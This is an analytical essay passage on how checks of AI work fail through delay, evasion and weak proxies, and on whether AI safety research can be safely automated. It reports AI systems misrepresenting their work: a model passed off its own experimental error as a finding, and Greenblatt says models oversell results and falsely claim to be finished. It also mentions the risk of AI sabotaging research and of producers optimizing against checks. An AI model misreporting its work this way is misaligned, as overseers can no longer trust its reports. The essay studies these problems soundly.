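An accurate check can also fail because its results come too late. Suppose a firm lets AI make 1,000 decisions a month, 50 of them wrong. A quick check misses a fifth of the wrong ones, so ten a month take effect. The firm could instead wait for outcomes, which reveal every mistake after twelve months and, we assume, show the firm how to prevent further ones. By then 600 wrong decisions have taken effect, as many as the quick check would let through in 60 months. In general, if the slow check takes *d* months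 and the quick one misses a share *a* of wrong outputs, the quick check results in less harm until month *d*/*a*.

The answer changes if the producer is optimizing against the quick check. If repeated attempts raise the share the check misses from 0.2 to 0.8, the break-even point falls from 60 months to 15. A test suite that worked well on ordinary code may then be the worse choice within little more than a year. To see this, the firm needs separate estimates of *d* and *a*, which any single score combines.

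A defender would rightly say that the firm doesn't have to choose, because it can use the quick check now and learn from outcomes later. This is usually the best policy, and in the example it cuts the harm to 120 wrong decisions. But it works only if the checks have different weaknesses. Two quick checks that miss the same mistakes would still let through ten a month, however high each ranks.

### Automating safety research

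Many AI safety researchers hope that AI will soon do much of their work, because they don't expect people to have enough time to do it alone. This plan depends on whether people can tell good research done by AI from bad.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith ranks kinds of research by how hard they are to evaluate. The easiest is research whose success shows up as a number that rises or falls. Next is ordinary experimental science, where researchers have long experience of judging each other's work. Conceptual research, such as an argument about how a future system would behave, is the hardest because there is no number or experiment to settle it. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about automating experimental research, and he thinks success there would help with conceptual research. He treats the danger that AI systems might deliberately undermine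 the research as a separate problem.

This is the strongest case for a single spectrum in safety strategy. Ranking claims and checks within one field avoids much of the trouble with ranking whole domains. It also suggests an order of work, with more checkable results supporting less checkable ones.

Even so, the three kinds of research differ on several dimensions at once. An argument about future systems takes an afternoon to read and any number of experts can comment on it, so it can get feedback sooner than an experiment that runs for months. Research that tries to raise a score gets the fastest feedback, but it is also the most vulnerable to producers who optimize for the score itself. If a new training method halves the rate of misbehaviour that a test detects, the models may be behaving better, or the test may be catching less. Working out what the test measures is conceptual research.

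Experimental science can go wrong in the same place. In one of Hong and colleagues' tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Anyone could have exposed the mistake quickly and easily by rerunning the experiment with a higher limit. But a reviewer would first have had to suspect the set-up, and a polished report gives little reason to do so.

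In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, writes that in his experience leading models oversell their work, play down problems, and sometimes stop early while claiming to have finished. He sees this mostly on large and difficult tasks whose results a program can't easily check. If he is right, models make more mistakes on the same tasks where checks miss more of them. A laboratory that used coding tasks with good tests to estimate a model's reliability in safety research would then overestimate it.

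Greenblatt's argument partly supports the spectrum, since it links a model's conduct to how easily people can check its work. But his evidence comes largely from his own use of the models, and the tasks he describes are long and unfamiliar as well as hard to check, so it is difficult to say which of these features matters most. Dividing the work into shorter pieces should help if length is the problem, but it would change little if models have learned that nobody checks the kinds of claim involved.

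### Matching the remedy to the weak dimension

The alternative to ranking a task on a single scale is to grade the method for checking it on each dimension and improve the weakest one. Different weaknesses need different fixes, and a fix for one may not help with another.

| Weak dimension | Remedy | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Checking cost | More computing, or AI critics that point people to a specific error | Errors that no short excerpt reveals |
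| Delay | An earlier proxy for the final outcome | A producer that optimizes for the proxy |
| Agreement | Several judges, with separate scores for separate qualities | Disputes over which quality matters more |
| Coverage | Review of the specification by someone who did not write it | Goals that nobody has managed to put into words |
| Soundness | New tests that the producer has not seen, or a second check of a different kind | Mistakes that both checks miss |
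| Completeness | Expert review of a sample of rejected work | Experts who share the check's prejudices |
| Openness | Published files and checkers that run on ordinary computers | Claims that only a few specialists can read |

When results take years to arrive, we can estimate how much an early proxy helps. Suppose a laboratory has 20 research proposals and wants the one that will matter most in ten years. If it could see the future, it would choose a proposal that is on average about 1.87 standard deviations better than a typical one. If it instead chooses by a proxy whose correlation with the outcome is *r*, the expected gain is 1.87*r*, assuming that quality and proxy both follow bell curves. A proxy with a correlation of 0.5 would give about half the possible gain. The correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among rejected NeurIPS papers is 0.22, which would give a gain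 of 0.41 standard deviations. That is still better than choosing at random, and the proxy is available ten years sooner than the outcome.

Three safety research tasks that most people would call hard to verify are hard for different reasons. Reading a million lines of a model's work for signs of dishonesty takes a lot of labour, and more AI critics would help. Testing whether a safety method still works after two years of use is slow, and extra computing can't speed it up, though a good proxy might. Experts disagree about which of two research programmes deserves funding. A larger panel would make the verdict more stable, but if half the panel cares most about present harms and the other half about future ones, the laboratory has to choose its priorities before it can use the verdict.

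One objection to giving each task seven grades is that it is too complicated for policy. A minister or a company board wants to know whether a task is safe to hand over to AI. People would argue over the seven grades, while a rough order is available now. For some purposes the rough order is good enough. It correctly predicted that AI would master competition mathematics before graphic design, and it is a reasonable guide for a board that has to set priorities in an hour.

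The rough ranking is least useful for deciding how to spend money or whether to approve a system. If a board learns only that a domain is hard to verify, it knows to be careful but not what to buy. Doubling its computing budget will shorten the queue for work whose checks need a lot of computing, but it won't help with work whose results take years.

A workable compromise is to report each task's rough rank along with its weakest dimension. One entry might read "medium, because of delay" and another "medium, because the check is easy to satisfy". This adds a few words to each line of a policy document but keeps the information needed to choose a remedy. Unlike an average, it also prevents a strong grade for speed from hiding a weak one for soundness.

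It is unclear whether officials would agree on these labels. When AI raters applied Yin's six verification levels, their ratings matched Yin's only moderately, even though they had written instructions and a single scale. People may find it easier to say what is wrong with a check than to place it on a scale, but nobody seems to have tested this on real policy decisions.
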